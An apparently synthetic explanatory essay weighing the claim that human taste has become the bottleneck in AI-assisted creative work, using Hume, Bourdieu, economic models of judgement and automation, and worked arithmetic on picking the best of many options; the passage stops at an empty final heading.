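# Human taste as the bottleneck in AI-assisted creative work, and the case for quality over speed of output

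## What is the claim that taste is now the bottleneck?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music and software from short written instructions, at a cost per piece close to zero. A graphic designer who once drew three logos in a week can now get a hundred in minutes, but the client still wants only one. Somebody has to look through the hundred, throw most of them out and work up whatever is left. Many designers, founders and economists now think this is the hard part of creative work, which they describe by saying that taste has become the bottleneck.

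A bottleneck is the step that limits how much a whole process can produce, so speeding up the other steps adds little. Creative work has three main steps: generating a pool of options, screening the pool by comparing the options and dropping most of them, and developing the few that remain into finished pieces.

Invented figures for the logo job show how the bottleneck moves away from drawing. Suppose the designer used to spend thirty hours drawing three candidates, one hour choosing and nine hours finishing. With AI, generating a hundred candidates takes six minutes. Looking at each for five minutes takes eight hours and twenty minutes, and finishing still takes nine hours. Halving the generation time again would save three minutes, while halving the screening time would save more than four hours. Comparison also gets harder faster than the pool grows, because three logos make three possible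 pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

The claim doesn't fully follow from these figures. Finishing takes longer than screening here, so screening becomes the bottleneck only where AI has also made finishing quick. The designer also doesn't have to ask for a hundred logos when ten might be enough.

### One word, three abilities

Taste is the ability to tell better work from worse in a given setting. It differs from preferences, which everyone has and nobody can be wrong about. Economists use the broader term "judgement" for knowing what is worth doing and what an outcome is worth, and taste is judgement applied to creative work. Creative direction is the larger job of using taste to decide what should be made, set the standard for it and steer other people or a tool towards that standard.

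People use "taste" for three separate abilities. Huxiu's *当我们谈论品味的时候，到底在谈论什么？* (July 2026), a Chinese essay on what people mean by the word, lists them as choosing what is worth making, getting a piece right, and knowing when to stop. A person can have one without the others. A designer might pick the best of a hundred logos but miss that the client needed a new name more than a new logo. Another might pick well and then keep revising the chosen logo until it is worse.

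The debate took off in February 2026, and its leading voices meant different abilities by "taste". Paul Graham, cofounder of the startup investor Y Combinator, meant the ability to choose what to make. *Have good taste?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he predicted on X on 14 February that once everybody can produce whatever they like, people will stand out mainly by what they decide to produce. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed on 16 February with "Taste is a new core skill." Both dates come from *Is taste a 'new core skill'?* (technewsforg33ks, 2026), a repost of a Business Insider story. Brockman did not specify which ability he meant. Huxiu reads his sentence as a forecast that people will spend more of their working day selecting, ranking and setting priorities.

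Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, had already called taste the engineering differentiator of 2026 in a January post, and agreed with Graham that the hard part is knowing what to build and what to leave out. Later in February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, applied the word to recruiters, who need a feel for where AI research is heading. By April the emphasis had moved again, and the title of an interview with Brockman at an event run by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), names human attention as the new bottleneck. Attention is a different constraint from taste, because a studio can relieve a shortage of attention by hiring more reviewers, but that doesn't help if few of them can judge.

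Designers and creative directors tend to emphasize the second and third abilities. Adobe Design's *Taste over haste* says a designer's edge is noticing that something is not quite right and caring enough to keep working on it. In the same article, the creative director Orlando Ruiz describes taste as having a point of view and committing to it, which is closer to creative direction. Muse by Clios' *Why Taste—not Talent or Tech—Offers the Real Advantage*, which draws on conversations with 48 creatives in more than 20 countries, emphasizes knowing when to stop, arguing that AI tools cannot tell a finished piece from one that is merely complete. In August, the designer Andrew Shea argued more broadly in It's Nice That's *No shortcuts* that the capacity for judgement now matters more than the capacity for execution.

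Some of this vagueness helps the people promoting the idea. Matt Slotnick, a software founder, wrote in February that the taste idea works because "it's nebulous, unassailable, and it feeds the ego". Several of its promoters also have something to sell, and OpenAI and Adobe both supply AI tools to the people whose taste they praise. According to didoriot's *Taste is a new core skill*, the investor Will Manidis makes a sharper complaint, that the thesis demotes people to consumers while machines do the creating. This complaint has force against screening alone, where a person chooses among finished options as a shopper does, but much less against creative direction, where the person decides what the options will be.

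Evidence that people exercise taste when they work with AI is easy to find but hard to interpret. In *SuperSkillsStack*, Huang and Poon (2026) analysed written reflections from 80 student design teams in Singapore and found taste in every one. But they counted any passage in which students evaluated or refined AI output as taste, and the assignment had asked teams where AI worked badly and what they did about it, so this result was close to guaranteed. It shows that students make choices about AI output, but not whether those choices are good.

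### Is taste a skill?

Calling taste a skill implies that some people are better at it than others and that practice helps. The philosopher David Hume defended both ideas in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. He granted that a feeling of pleasure can't be false, because it refers to nothing outside itself, but he pointed out that no one takes seriously a reader who ranks the poet John Ogilby equal to Milton. He used a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how some people perceive what others miss. Two men taste wine from a cask, and one calls it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron. The company laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

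Hume used this to describe a good critic. Such a critic has good sense, which includes judging how well a work suits its purpose, and delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. The critic also has practice in the art, has compared many works, and is free from prejudice. Few people have all five qualities, and Hume defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of those who do.

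Hume distrusted first looks, because hurry confuses the judgement and because showy work pleases at first and then loses its appeal. A designer who gives each of the hundred logos a few seconds is working under those conditions. Hume also thought that practice trains judgement in a particular art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* points out that learning to judge epic poetry does not make anyone a judge of architecture. On Hume's account, then, taste is a skill specific to each art, and Brockman's single "core skill" looks more like a collection of skills. Graham seems to accept this. When people on X mocked the tech industry's clothes, he replied that taste in clothing isn't important.

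Not everyone agrees that taste is so local. Nguyen, in *Why We Like Things*, says the Bauhaus, the German design school, taught first-year students line, form, colour and material before they chose a craft because it believed a trained eye carries over from one medium to another. Nguyen also traces the economic argument for taste back well before AI. In 1835, British factories outproduced everyone but French goods dominated the luxury market, so the British politician William Ewart urged Parliament to spread knowledge of design, and publicly funded design schools followed.

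Hume allowed that two people can disagree about taste with neither being wrong. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and arguing against these preferences is pointless. Two good designers may likewise choose different logos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder problem, circularity: the best works are those that true critics endorse, and true critics seem to be those who endorse the best works. Identifying critics by Hume's five marks doesn't solve this, because someone must still judge whether a critic is delicate enough or has compared the right things.

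The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1984), in *Distinction*, gave a different account of who counts as a good judge. His main target was Kant, but his argument also applies to Hume. In surveys, people's preferences in literature, painting and music were closely tied to their education and secondarily to their social origin. He argued that understanding a work of art requires a code, and that people who learn the code at home as children forget they ever learned it, so their ease looks like a natural gift. Taste "classifies the classifier," in his words, because people reveal their own social position when they call one thing refined and another vulgar. This makes social differences look legitimate, whether or not anyone intends it.

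On Bourdieu's view, taste can be learned, but what people learn is largely the code of a particular group. The Star's *Is taste the one thing AI can't replace?* (2026) describes a class in tasteful AI-assisted design for tech workers, and quotes advice to students to watch every Wes Anderson film and spend an hour a day on the image-sharing site Pinterest. Hume would recognise this as practice and comparison, while Bourdieu would ask why the students should watch Wes Anderson in particular. By Bourdieu's reasoning, an employer who hires for taste may be hiring for background and calling it merit. It's Her Factory's *Aesthetic Taste in the AI era* similarly reads the industry's talk of taste as a claim to executive authority, on the grounds that those who can discern should lead.

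Bourdieu's evidence comes from France in the 1960s and 1970s, as Weininger, a scholar of his work, notes, and the link between class and preference may be stronger or weaker elsewhere. Nguyen objects that the theory leaves out private reasons for liking things, such as a flavour that recalls a former partner. In commercial work, taste can also be a practical skill as well as a class marker. If a bank's customers share a code of taste, a designer who knows it well will choose better logos for that bank, however the designer learned it. But "better" here means better for a particular audience, so a claim that taste is scarce has to name the audience.

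### How studies measure creative quality

Hume's wine tasters had a key to prove them right. A logo has no cask to empty, so researchers rely on stand-ins.

Blind expert ratings are the closest thing to Hume's joint verdict. Several judges score each piece separately, without knowing who or what made it, and the researchers average the scores and check how much the judges agree. They often express differences in standard deviations, a measure of spread. If ratings average 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a piece that scores 6.5 is one standard deviation above the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, that puts it ahead of about 84 per cent of the pool. Hiding the maker's identity removes one source of prejudice, but it doesn't remove the influence of a schooling that all the judges share, which is Bourdieu's worry. High agreement may even result from that schooling. Averages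 also hide disagreement, so a poster that some judges admire can get the same score as one that none do. Two ratings of 9 and two of 1 have the same mean as four ratings of 5.

Researchers measure purchase intent by asking likely buyers how probable it is that they would buy a product. The method works even on ideas that exist only as a paragraph, and it replaces the expert's judgment with the customer's. But respondents spend no money, and they answer from the kind of first impression that Hume distrusted.

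Sales show what people bought, but they also reflect price, advertising, shelf position and the seller's fame. Steve Jobs said in a 1996 documentary that Microsoft had no taste. *LLMs don't have Taste Buds* (Moussa, 2026) notes that Microsoft held most of the personal computer market at the time. Either Jobs was wrong or sales were measuring something other than taste. Usage, such as hours played or repeat visits, is better for identifying work that people keep enjoying, though it suits games more than logos, which people take in at a glance.

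Sales and usage data have a more serious flaw as evidence about taste, because they exist only for released work. The ninety-nine rejected logos have no sales record, so market data alone cannot show whether the designer picked the best one. To test that, someone would have to rate or trial the rejected logos too.

### The argument, step by step

Put together, the case that advocates make runs as follows.

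1. Production is cheap. AI supplies competent drafts at almost no cost.
2. Screening is not cheap. Each option still takes a person's time and attention.
3. Good screening is rare. Most people, including most professionals, cannot reliably pick the best option from a large pool.
4. AI cannot supply good screening.
5. Therefore judgement gains value, and creators should put quality before volume.

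Hume supports the third step, that good taste is rare, and many in the industry would agree. Sam Gerstenzan, formerly of the payments company Stripe, wrote that taste is so rare in Silicon Valley that everyone asked to name its five best judges would give the same names. But his claim is about the very best judges. A neighbourhood bakery's logo may need only a competent judge, and competent judges could be plentiful.

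The argument depends most on the fourth step, because if a machine could screen well, screening would take as little effort as production. Sari Azout, whose company Sublime runs a platform for collecting ideas and images, states this step flatly in a passage that It's Her Factory quotes: AI can make anything but can't tell what is worth making. But Nan Yu, head of product at the software company Linear, told readers in February that they probably don't have better taste than AI.

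The fifth step contains two conclusions: judgement gains value, and creators should put quality first. The first is an economic claim that holds only if production and judgement are complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other. The second is advice about output velocity, the number of finished pieces creators release per unit of time. Private drafts don't count, so a designer who generates a hundred logos and delivers one has a low output velocity. A studio could accept the first four steps and still release everything it makes, leaving the audience to do the screening. The case for releasing less therefore needs a further premise, that releasing weak work harms its maker.

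## Why would cheaper production make judgement more valuable?

In a 1971 essay about organisations in a world full of information, the economist Herbert Simon explained how plenty of one thing makes another scarce. His neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and the neighbourhood soon had a lot of rabbits. Whether it had too many depended on the supply of lettuce, so a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information uses up its readers' attention in the same way, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long extracts from the essay.

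Simon added that the recipient bears most of the cost. He suggested that his friends recalculate the price of their newspaper to include the hours they spent reading it. Similarly, the hundred AI logos cost pennies to make but take a working day to look at. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes another of Simon's examples, in which a foreign office's teleprinters fell behind whenever world events got busy. The office bought much faster printers, apparently without considering whether the foreign minister could read any faster.

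Simon's test for a new machine or department was whether it takes in more information than it puts out. By that test, an AI tool that turns one sentence into a hundred logos adds to the designer's problem, while a tool that narrowed a hundred logos to three would reduce it.

So far this concerns attention, not taste. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel, argued that attention is a series of operations: recognising what deserves a look, following it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying that out and learning from the result. People can differ in how well they interpret and choose, so Deutsch's account allows for skill. But neither man worked out how valuable a skilled reader would be as the volume of paper grew.

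### Finding the next improvement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, treated AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, and said that people exercise judgement when nobody can write the goal down as code. They added that better prediction raises the return to some types of judgement but lowers it for others. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) defined judgement as the effort of working out what each outcome would be worth, and found that it complements prediction as long as judging is not too difficult.

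Their later model is simpler and fits creative work better. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, borrow their title from Steve Jobs's description of the computer. They imagine a worker who improves a piece in rounds. In each round she spots a possible improvement with probability g. If she does, she gains M, which is the value of the improvement minus the effort of making it, and goes on to another round. If she doesn't, the work stops. The value of the whole process, V, is therefore

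V = g(M + V), which rearranges to V = gM/(1 − g).

The fraction g/(1 − g) is the average number of improvements she makes. A worker with g = 0.5 makes one on average and a worker with g = 0.8 makes four. If a tool doubles M from 1 to 2, the first worker's output rises from 1 to 2 and the second's from 4 to 8, so the tool adds four times as much output for the worker who is better at seeing what to do next.

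Agrawal and colleagues call this ability opportunity judgement. In their model it always complements the tool, because the tool makes each improvement more profitable and someone who finds more improvements earns that profit more often. The gap between the two workers widens from 3 to 6, though the better one still produces four times as much. The result also depends on the tool not changing g. If AI also suggested improvements and raised the first worker's g to 0.8, both workers would produce 8 and the better judge's advantage would disappear.

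The paper uses a separate term, payoff judgement, for the ability to recognise a successful result and get the value out of it. A writer uses it when she reads a draft and decides whether it works. Payoff judgement does not always complement the tool, because people work less hard when they have help. Suppose a successful revision is worth 10 to a designer who recognises it, with effort measured in the same units. By hand, she succeeds 60 per cent of the time with 2 units of effort. With the tool, she succeeds 50 per cent of the time with 0.4 units. If she recognises every success, the tool raises her net gain from 4 to 4.6. If she recognises only four in five, and her effort and success rates stay the same, it raises her net gain from 2.8 to 3.6. The tool helps her in both cases, but it helps more when she is the worse judge. If the tool had raised her success rate, the better judge would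 have gained more.

In the version that Agrawal and colleagues solve in full, the lower effort exactly cancels the help from the tool, so the success rate does not change and payoff judgement is worth the same with or without the tool. This complicates the claim about taste, because picking the best logo out of a hundred is closer to payoff judgement. Opportunity judgement is close to Graham's idea of choosing what to make, and it also covers noticing that a piece could still be better. So the guaranteed result supports the value of creative direction, but the value of screening depends on how people respond to the tool. The model leaves out knowing when to stop, since the worker stops when she runs out of ideas and nothing she does makes the piece worse.

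The same model suggests that AI could narrow the gaps between workers before it widens them. The tool substitutes for implementation skill, such as drawing, so it helps people who draw badly the most. In the solved version, a worker with half the skill gets twice the boost. But people with good opportunity judgement use the tool more often, which widens the gaps, and this effect matters more as the tool improves. Inequality falls at first only if workers differ enough in implementation skill compared with opportunity judgement. If everyone draws equally well, it rises from the start. A later rise would not prove that judgement had become more valuable, because the formula produces one even among workers with identical judgement. It boosts weak drawers so much that they eventually overtake strong ones, a result that reflects the formula more than how design studios work.

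Some evidence supports the split between implementation and judgement. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Roldán-Monés of a university debating competition in which randomly chosen participants got an AI tool. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger debaters improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues read clarity as implementation and the rest as judgement, which is plausible, although the study did not measure the two skills separately.

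### More time for what is left

A designer's job involves many tasks, and AI usually takes over some of them before others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply to give the quality of the result. Michael Kremer used the name "O-ring" in 1993 for production in which one weak part spoils the whole, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

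Suppose a designer has nine hours to make a logo and spends three each on drafting, choosing and finishing. Each hour spent on a task adds 0.2 to its quality, up to a maximum of 1. Then AI takes over the drafting and does it exactly as well as she did.

| | Drafting | Choosing | Finishing | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by hand, 3 hours per task | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.216 |
| AI drafts, 4.5 hours for each remaining task | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.486 |

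The logo is more than twice as good, although the AI draws no better than the designer. All of the gain comes from the extra time she has for the other two tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It also makes her judgement more valuable at the margin. Raising the quality of her choosing by 0.1 would have added 0.036 to the job when she did everything by hand, and now adds 0.054.

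She also becomes harder to replace. Before any automation, letting a machine choose would have improved the logo if the machine's quality exceeded about 0.27, because she could have spent the freed hours on drafting and finishing. Once AI does the drafting, the machine has to reach 0.81 to be worth using. This is why Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise when firms automate part of a job, and distrust forecasts that simply count the tasks AI can do.

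The example assumes that more time makes people better at choosing. In Justified Posteriors' podcast interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, the economist Seth Benzell objected that some abilities don't work this way. If a machine could supply a basketball player's height, the player would not become more agile. Goldfarb replied that machines take over tasks, not skills, and that a doctor who no longer had to diagnose would spend more time with patients. He added that today's doctors might not be the right people for that job.

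Taste probably falls somewhere in between. Hume thought hurry confuses judgement, so extra hours should help a designer who has a good eye and too little time, but they won't do much for one who can't see the difference between the logos. If her choosing stayed at 0.6 however long she looked, her best option would be to spend five hours on finishing, which would bring the whole job to 0.36. That is still better than working by hand, but the studio would have a good reason to let somebody else choose.

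### The cost of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the real constraint is verification, the work of confirming that the output is what the person wanted, and that models built around judgement miss this. The paper studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which AI agents plan and act for themselves. In its account, verification stays scarce even as agents learn to spot opportunities and work out the best action, the abilities that Agrawal and colleagues reserve for people.

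They compare two costs for any task:

- Cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- Cost to verify = the checker's wage × the wait for feedback ÷ the checker's experience

Doubling both computing power and knowledge cuts the cost of automating to a quarter of what it was. Nothing comparable drives down the cost of verification. Feedback on an outcome takes milliseconds for an error in a program and years for an investment in a startup. Experts can often foresee the outcome, but they are expensive. If a checker with twice the experience earns three times the wage, each check costs one and a half times as much as before.

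In this model, even a person with the understanding to recognise good work on sight needs time to judge it, and the time needed grows with every agent added, which brings the argument back to Simon. The person also can't easily delegate the judging, because the standards are tacit and nobody can write them into a contract.

Creative work shares both of these difficulties. A creative director has limited time to look at logos, and would struggle to define "right for this client" precisely enough to hold a supplier to it. But judging quality differs from verification in other ways. Verification usually gives a yes or a no, whereas all hundred logos might be legible, correctly spelled and free of copied material, and the designer would still have to choose between them. Verification also relies on a fact that eventually becomes known, like the key in Hume's cask. A logo has no such fact to check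 against. The closest substitute is the audience's response, which may take hours for an online advertisement and years for a bank's brand identity.

Catalini and colleagues explain the early spread of chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code by the fact that people can check the results in seconds. A user can see at a glance whether a picture shows the dog she asked for, but not whether a better picture was available. For a birthday invitation she may not care, and then there is no bottleneck.

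The difference also affects who gets hired. In the model, a buyer pays for checking only if it costs less than a verification budget, which is high where failure is expensive, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Where the budget is too low, firms release the output unchecked. A dull poster seldom leads to a lawsuit, so much creative work would go unchecked. Catalini and colleagues do expect some creators to do well, but because of status, human connection and proof of who made a thing. A buyer who pays extra for a logo because a person drew it is not paying for that person's judgement.

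### When does a bottleneck pay?

People can earn very little for a step even when it holds up the whole process. Suppose ten studios each have one job a month, and good choosing adds $1,000 to the value of each job. A good chooser can handle one job a month or earn $200 doing something else. If there are eight good choosers, the studios bid against each other and the fee climbs towards $1,000. If there are twelve, the choosers undercut each other and the fee drops towards $200. If software chooses equally well for $50, no studio will pay a person more than that, even though choosing still adds $1,000 to each job.

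Agrawal and colleagues leave this competition out of the *Bicycles* model by assuming that workers earn the value they produce, so a person with a high g does well no matter how many others have one. That is reasonable for comparing workers, but it takes for granted that good judges are hard to replace, which is the point in dispute. O-ring automation can raise income for whoever does the remaining tasks, but this too depends on how many people could do them. Catalini and colleagues are the most explicit about this supply. In their model, good checkers are few because experience takes years to build and AI is taking over the junior work that used to provide it.

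How rare the remaining skill is depends on which part of a job AI takes over. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans draws on work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the difficult exceptions remain, fewer people can do the job, and wages can rise while employment falls. If a machine instead takes over the most expert part of a job, more people qualify for the rest and wages can fall. For logo design, it matters whether drawing or choosing was the rarer skill. If many people with a decent eye were kept out only because they couldn't draw, AI lets them in, and choosing could become the bottleneck while the pay for it falls.

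Demand matters too. In the logo job from the previous section, AI cut the time from 40 hours to about 17 and a half, and screening went from a fortieth of the work to nearly half. A designer can now finish about 2.3 logos in the time one used to take. Unless clients order more than twice as many logos, or want much more work on each one, the trade needs fewer designers, even if their judgement has become more central to the work.

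Clients may also be unable to tell good judgement from bad. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) models what happens then. Suppose telling careful work from careless work is worth $100 to a buyer, and an inspection costs $40 and succeeds half the time. The inspection is worth $50 on average, so the buyer pays for it. If AI makes careless work look better, so that inspections succeed only three times in ten, each is worth $30 and the buyer stops inspecting. Careful and careless makers then get the same price. Careful makers have higher costs, so they start to leave, which lowers the average quality and then the price. Judgement is as scarce as ever in this market, but people stop supplying it because buyers no longer pay extra for it.

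Even buyers who notice quality may not pay for it. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), users' ratings of AI-written text weakly predicted which model they chose but did not predict how much they bid. A null result from one study of text is weak evidence, and a company choosing a brand has more at stake than someone choosing a chatbot. But the finding fits a market in which good prose has become the minimum people expect.

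Machines are the other source of competition. Agrawal and colleagues assume that an automated system works with judgement somebody fixed in advance, and that this is at best as good as a person's and normally worse. Because the shortfall compounds, a machine with three quarters of the judgement of a worker with g = 0.8 (so g = 0.6) makes the process worth 1.5M instead of 4M. To match the worker, the machine would have to gain more than two and a half times as much from each improvement. Better tools also make the person more productive, which is why the paper predicts that progress in AI could slow full automation.

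Catalini and colleagues reply that the shortfall shrinks as people record more of what experts do. They call this the codifier's curse, because the work experts are paid for today also produces the data that can replace them. For example, a designer who picks logos on an AI platform leaves a record of every pick. Catalini and colleagues therefore describe the pay premium for unmeasured skills as "precarious". Their caution has some historical support. Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* points out that economists once thought machines could do only routine work, but machines went on to do non-routine work too.

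Machines could also take over only part of judgement. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, separates scoring a piece against a standard, deciding which standards matter, and authorising the organisation to act on the result. Their costs need not fall together. If scoring became very cheap, a firm might test a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three, and would then need someone to decide what to do when the scores conflicted. Hill offers this as a hypothesis to test. If it is right, a designer who mainly scores options has more to fear from AI than a creative director who sets the brief.

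Goldfarb accepts that a model with enough data could in principle learn to predict judgement, but notes that tastes change and the data may never be sufficient. In the Justified Posteriors interview, he says that machines built to serve people would, even at the limit, need people to tell them what people want. That could well be true, but it describes preferences more than taste. If reporting preferences were the only human task left, it would be indispensable, but almost anyone could do it.

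## How much are more options worth to an imperfect chooser?

A client who buys one logo doesn't care how good the other 99 were. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) built a theory of brainstorming on this point in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*. They argued that a firm looking for a new product would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 100 decent ones. A factory would rather have 100 decent units, because it has to scrap every bad one.

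Girotra and colleagues treated the quality of each idea as a random draw, a method they trace to a 2001 paper by Dahan and Mendelson on testing product concepts. In this model, the quality of the idea a group ends up with depends on how many ideas it generates, how good they are on average, how much they vary in quality, and how well the group can tell which are good.

Their experiment shows why the average is a poor guide. Groups of four, drawn from 44 product-design students, spent 30 minutes inventing products for other students. A group produced about 28 ideas when its members worked alone for the first ten minutes, compared with 12 when they worked together throughout. A panel of MBA students then rated each idea's business value from 1 to 10. The average idea was only 0.27 points better when members started alone, but the five best ideas were 0.85 points better.

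### The best of many draws

Suppose the quality of a designer's logos follows a bell curve. On average, the best of ten is then 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is 2.51 above it, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, by the essayist Gwern. The formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.24 for the best of a thousand. On the earlier rating scale, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, these three logos would score about 7.3, 8.8 and 9.9.

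The first tenfold increase adds 0.97 standard deviations, and the next adds only 0.73. The eleventh logo has a one in eleven chance of being the best so far, while the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance, and a logo that beats a strong leader usually does so by a small margin.

These figures describe the best logo in the pool. The designer gets that logo only if she can recognise it.

### Choosing with an imperfect eye

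A chooser's impression of a logo depends partly on its quality and partly on noise, such as her mood or a colour she happens to like. The correlation r measures how closely her impressions follow true quality. At r = 1 she ranks every logo correctly, and at r = 0 her choices are no better than random.

When a logo looks two standard deviations better than average, its true quality is on average only 2r standard deviations better, because part of its apparent lead comes from noise. By choosing the logo she likes best, she therefore gets, on average, a fraction r of the gain she would get from choosing the best logo in the pool.

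| Options in the pool | Best in the pool | Chosen at r = 0.3 | Chosen at r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

A designer with r = 0.3 who goes from ten logos to a thousand raises her result from 0.46 to 0.97. If she keeps to ten logos and doubles her accuracy instead, she reaches 0.92. If she starts with a hundred logos, doubling her accuracy is clearly better, because it raises her result from 0.75 to 1.50, while expanding the pool to 10,000 raises it only to about 1.16.

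The assumed r of 0.3 is higher than the correlation in Girotra and colleagues' experiment, where the groups' rankings of their own ideas correlated with the judges' ratings at below 0.2. The 0.85-point advantage in the best ideas also disappeared among the ideas the groups selected.

The table also shows that options and judgement are complements. A larger pool makes good judgement more valuable, as advocates of taste claim, but the effect is modest. Raising r by 0.1 adds 0.15 standard deviations with ten options, 0.25 with a hundred and 0.32 with a thousand, so the same improvement in judgement is worth only about twice as much with a hundred times as many options. Better judgement also makes each extra option more valuable, and a designer with r = 0 gains nothing from a larger pool.

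The favourite from a larger pool also falls further short of how good it looks. At r = 0.3, the favourite among ten logos looks 1.54 standard deviations above average but is only 0.46 above. Among a hundred, it looks 2.51 above but is only 0.75 above, so the gap between impression and quality grows from 1.08 to 1.76.

An imperfect chooser's favourite is rarely the best option. *Why the tails come apart* gives an example from baseball, where the pitches that leave the hand fastest are not the ones that cross the plate fastest, although the two speeds are closely related. In Gwern's simulations, a chooser whose judgement correlates with true quality at r = 0.25 finds the best of ten options 18 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for a random pick. To find the best half the time, she needs an r of about 0.78 with ten options and 0.91 with a hundred. But Gwern points out that finding the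 very best is a harsh test, and a client would probably be happy with the second-best logo of a hundred.

### What fits into a working day

Suppose a designer works an eight-hour day, and each logo takes her an hour to make and five minutes to look at. She gets through seven. The table shows how many she gets through as making gets faster but looking still takes five minutes.

| Time to make one option | Options in eight hours | Best in the pool | Chosen at r = 0.3 |
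|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 7 | 1.35 | 0.41 |
| 10 minutes | 32 | 2.07 | 0.62 |
| 1 minute | 80 | 2.43 | 0.73 |
| None | 96 | 2.49 | 0.75 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first cut in making time, from an hour to ten minutes. Once making options takes no time, she can still screen only 96, so a faster generator adds nothing more. If she could screen twice as fast without losing accuracy, she would get through 192 options and reach 0.82. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 with the original 96 would bring her to 1.00.

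She could also look more slowly. At fifty minutes per logo she would see only nine, and the best of nine averages 1.49 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing carefully from nine beats choosing quickly from 96 if the extra time raises her r from 0.3 to just over 0.5. That may be realistic for someone with a trained eye who has been rushing. Fatigue also reduces the benefit of a large pool. Going from ten options to a hundred improves her expected pick only if her r stays above about 0.18, so a designer who is bored by the sixtieth logo could do worse than one who stopped at ten.

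Time spent comparing also competes with time spent finishing. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models this trade-off for teams that first search for ideas and then develop a few of them. An idea that arrives during the search has to compete with the others for a place. When an idea arrives with little development time left, comparing it isn't worth the time. Teams then keep it without comparing it, because they expect some credit for each extra proposal. In one numerical example, teams compare a new idea only while at least half the development stage remains. Whatever a team's taste, the ideas it doesn't screen will on average be of average quality.

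The same paper reports an experiment in which access to an AI assistant during the search stage enlarged a team's pool from about 4 ideas to about 20. This raises the best idea in the pool from 1.03 to 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A pool of 20 already provides most of the gain that a much larger pool would.

### When to stop, and where to look first

A designer can look at logos one at a time and stop when she has a good one, rather than fixing the size of the pool in advance. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best way to do this. He imagined Pandora facing closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and a fee for opening it. She may open as many as she likes but keeps only the best reward she finds.

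Weitzman gave each box a reservation price, the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. She should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once she holds a reward better than the reservation price of every box still closed.

Under this rule, a designer with a weak eye should stop looking at new logos early. Suppose the effort of looking at one more logo offsets a gain of 0.083 standard deviations in quality. If she sees quality perfectly, she should take the first logo at least one standard deviation above average, which takes about six looks. If the effort falls to a tenth of that, she should hold out for two standard deviations, which takes about 45 looks. But with the original effort and r = 0.3, she should take the first logo that looks at least 0.27 standard deviations above average, after two or three looks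 on average, because looking longer would mostly turn up logos that seem better only through errors in her judgment.

Weitzman found, surprisingly, that risky boxes should often be opened first. In his example, a firm can research two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10 per cent per period, researching alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the firm does slightly better by starting with omega, with an expected value of 56.3 compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the firm can skip alpha, and if omega fails, it can still research alpha. How bad a box's worst rewards are doesn't affect when Pandora should open it, because she can always reject them.

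*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to ideas from large language models and concludes that "variance is your friend". A firm can discard bad ideas, so it should prefer a source whose ideas vary widely in quality.

This advice depends on the chooser more than it may seem to. Suppose a safe tool makes logos that average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and a bold tool makes logos that average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2. A perfect chooser with ten logos from each gets 6.54 from the safe tool and 7.58 from the bold one. At r = 0.6 the bold tool still wins, by 6.35 to 5.92. At r = 0.3 the safe tool wins by a hair, 5.46 to 5.42, because the chooser can't find enough of the bold tool's good logos to make up for its lower average. With a hundred logos from each, the bold tool wins again. (All this assumes that her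 eye is equally reliable with both tools, whereas large differences are probably easier to see.)

### Where the arithmetic changes

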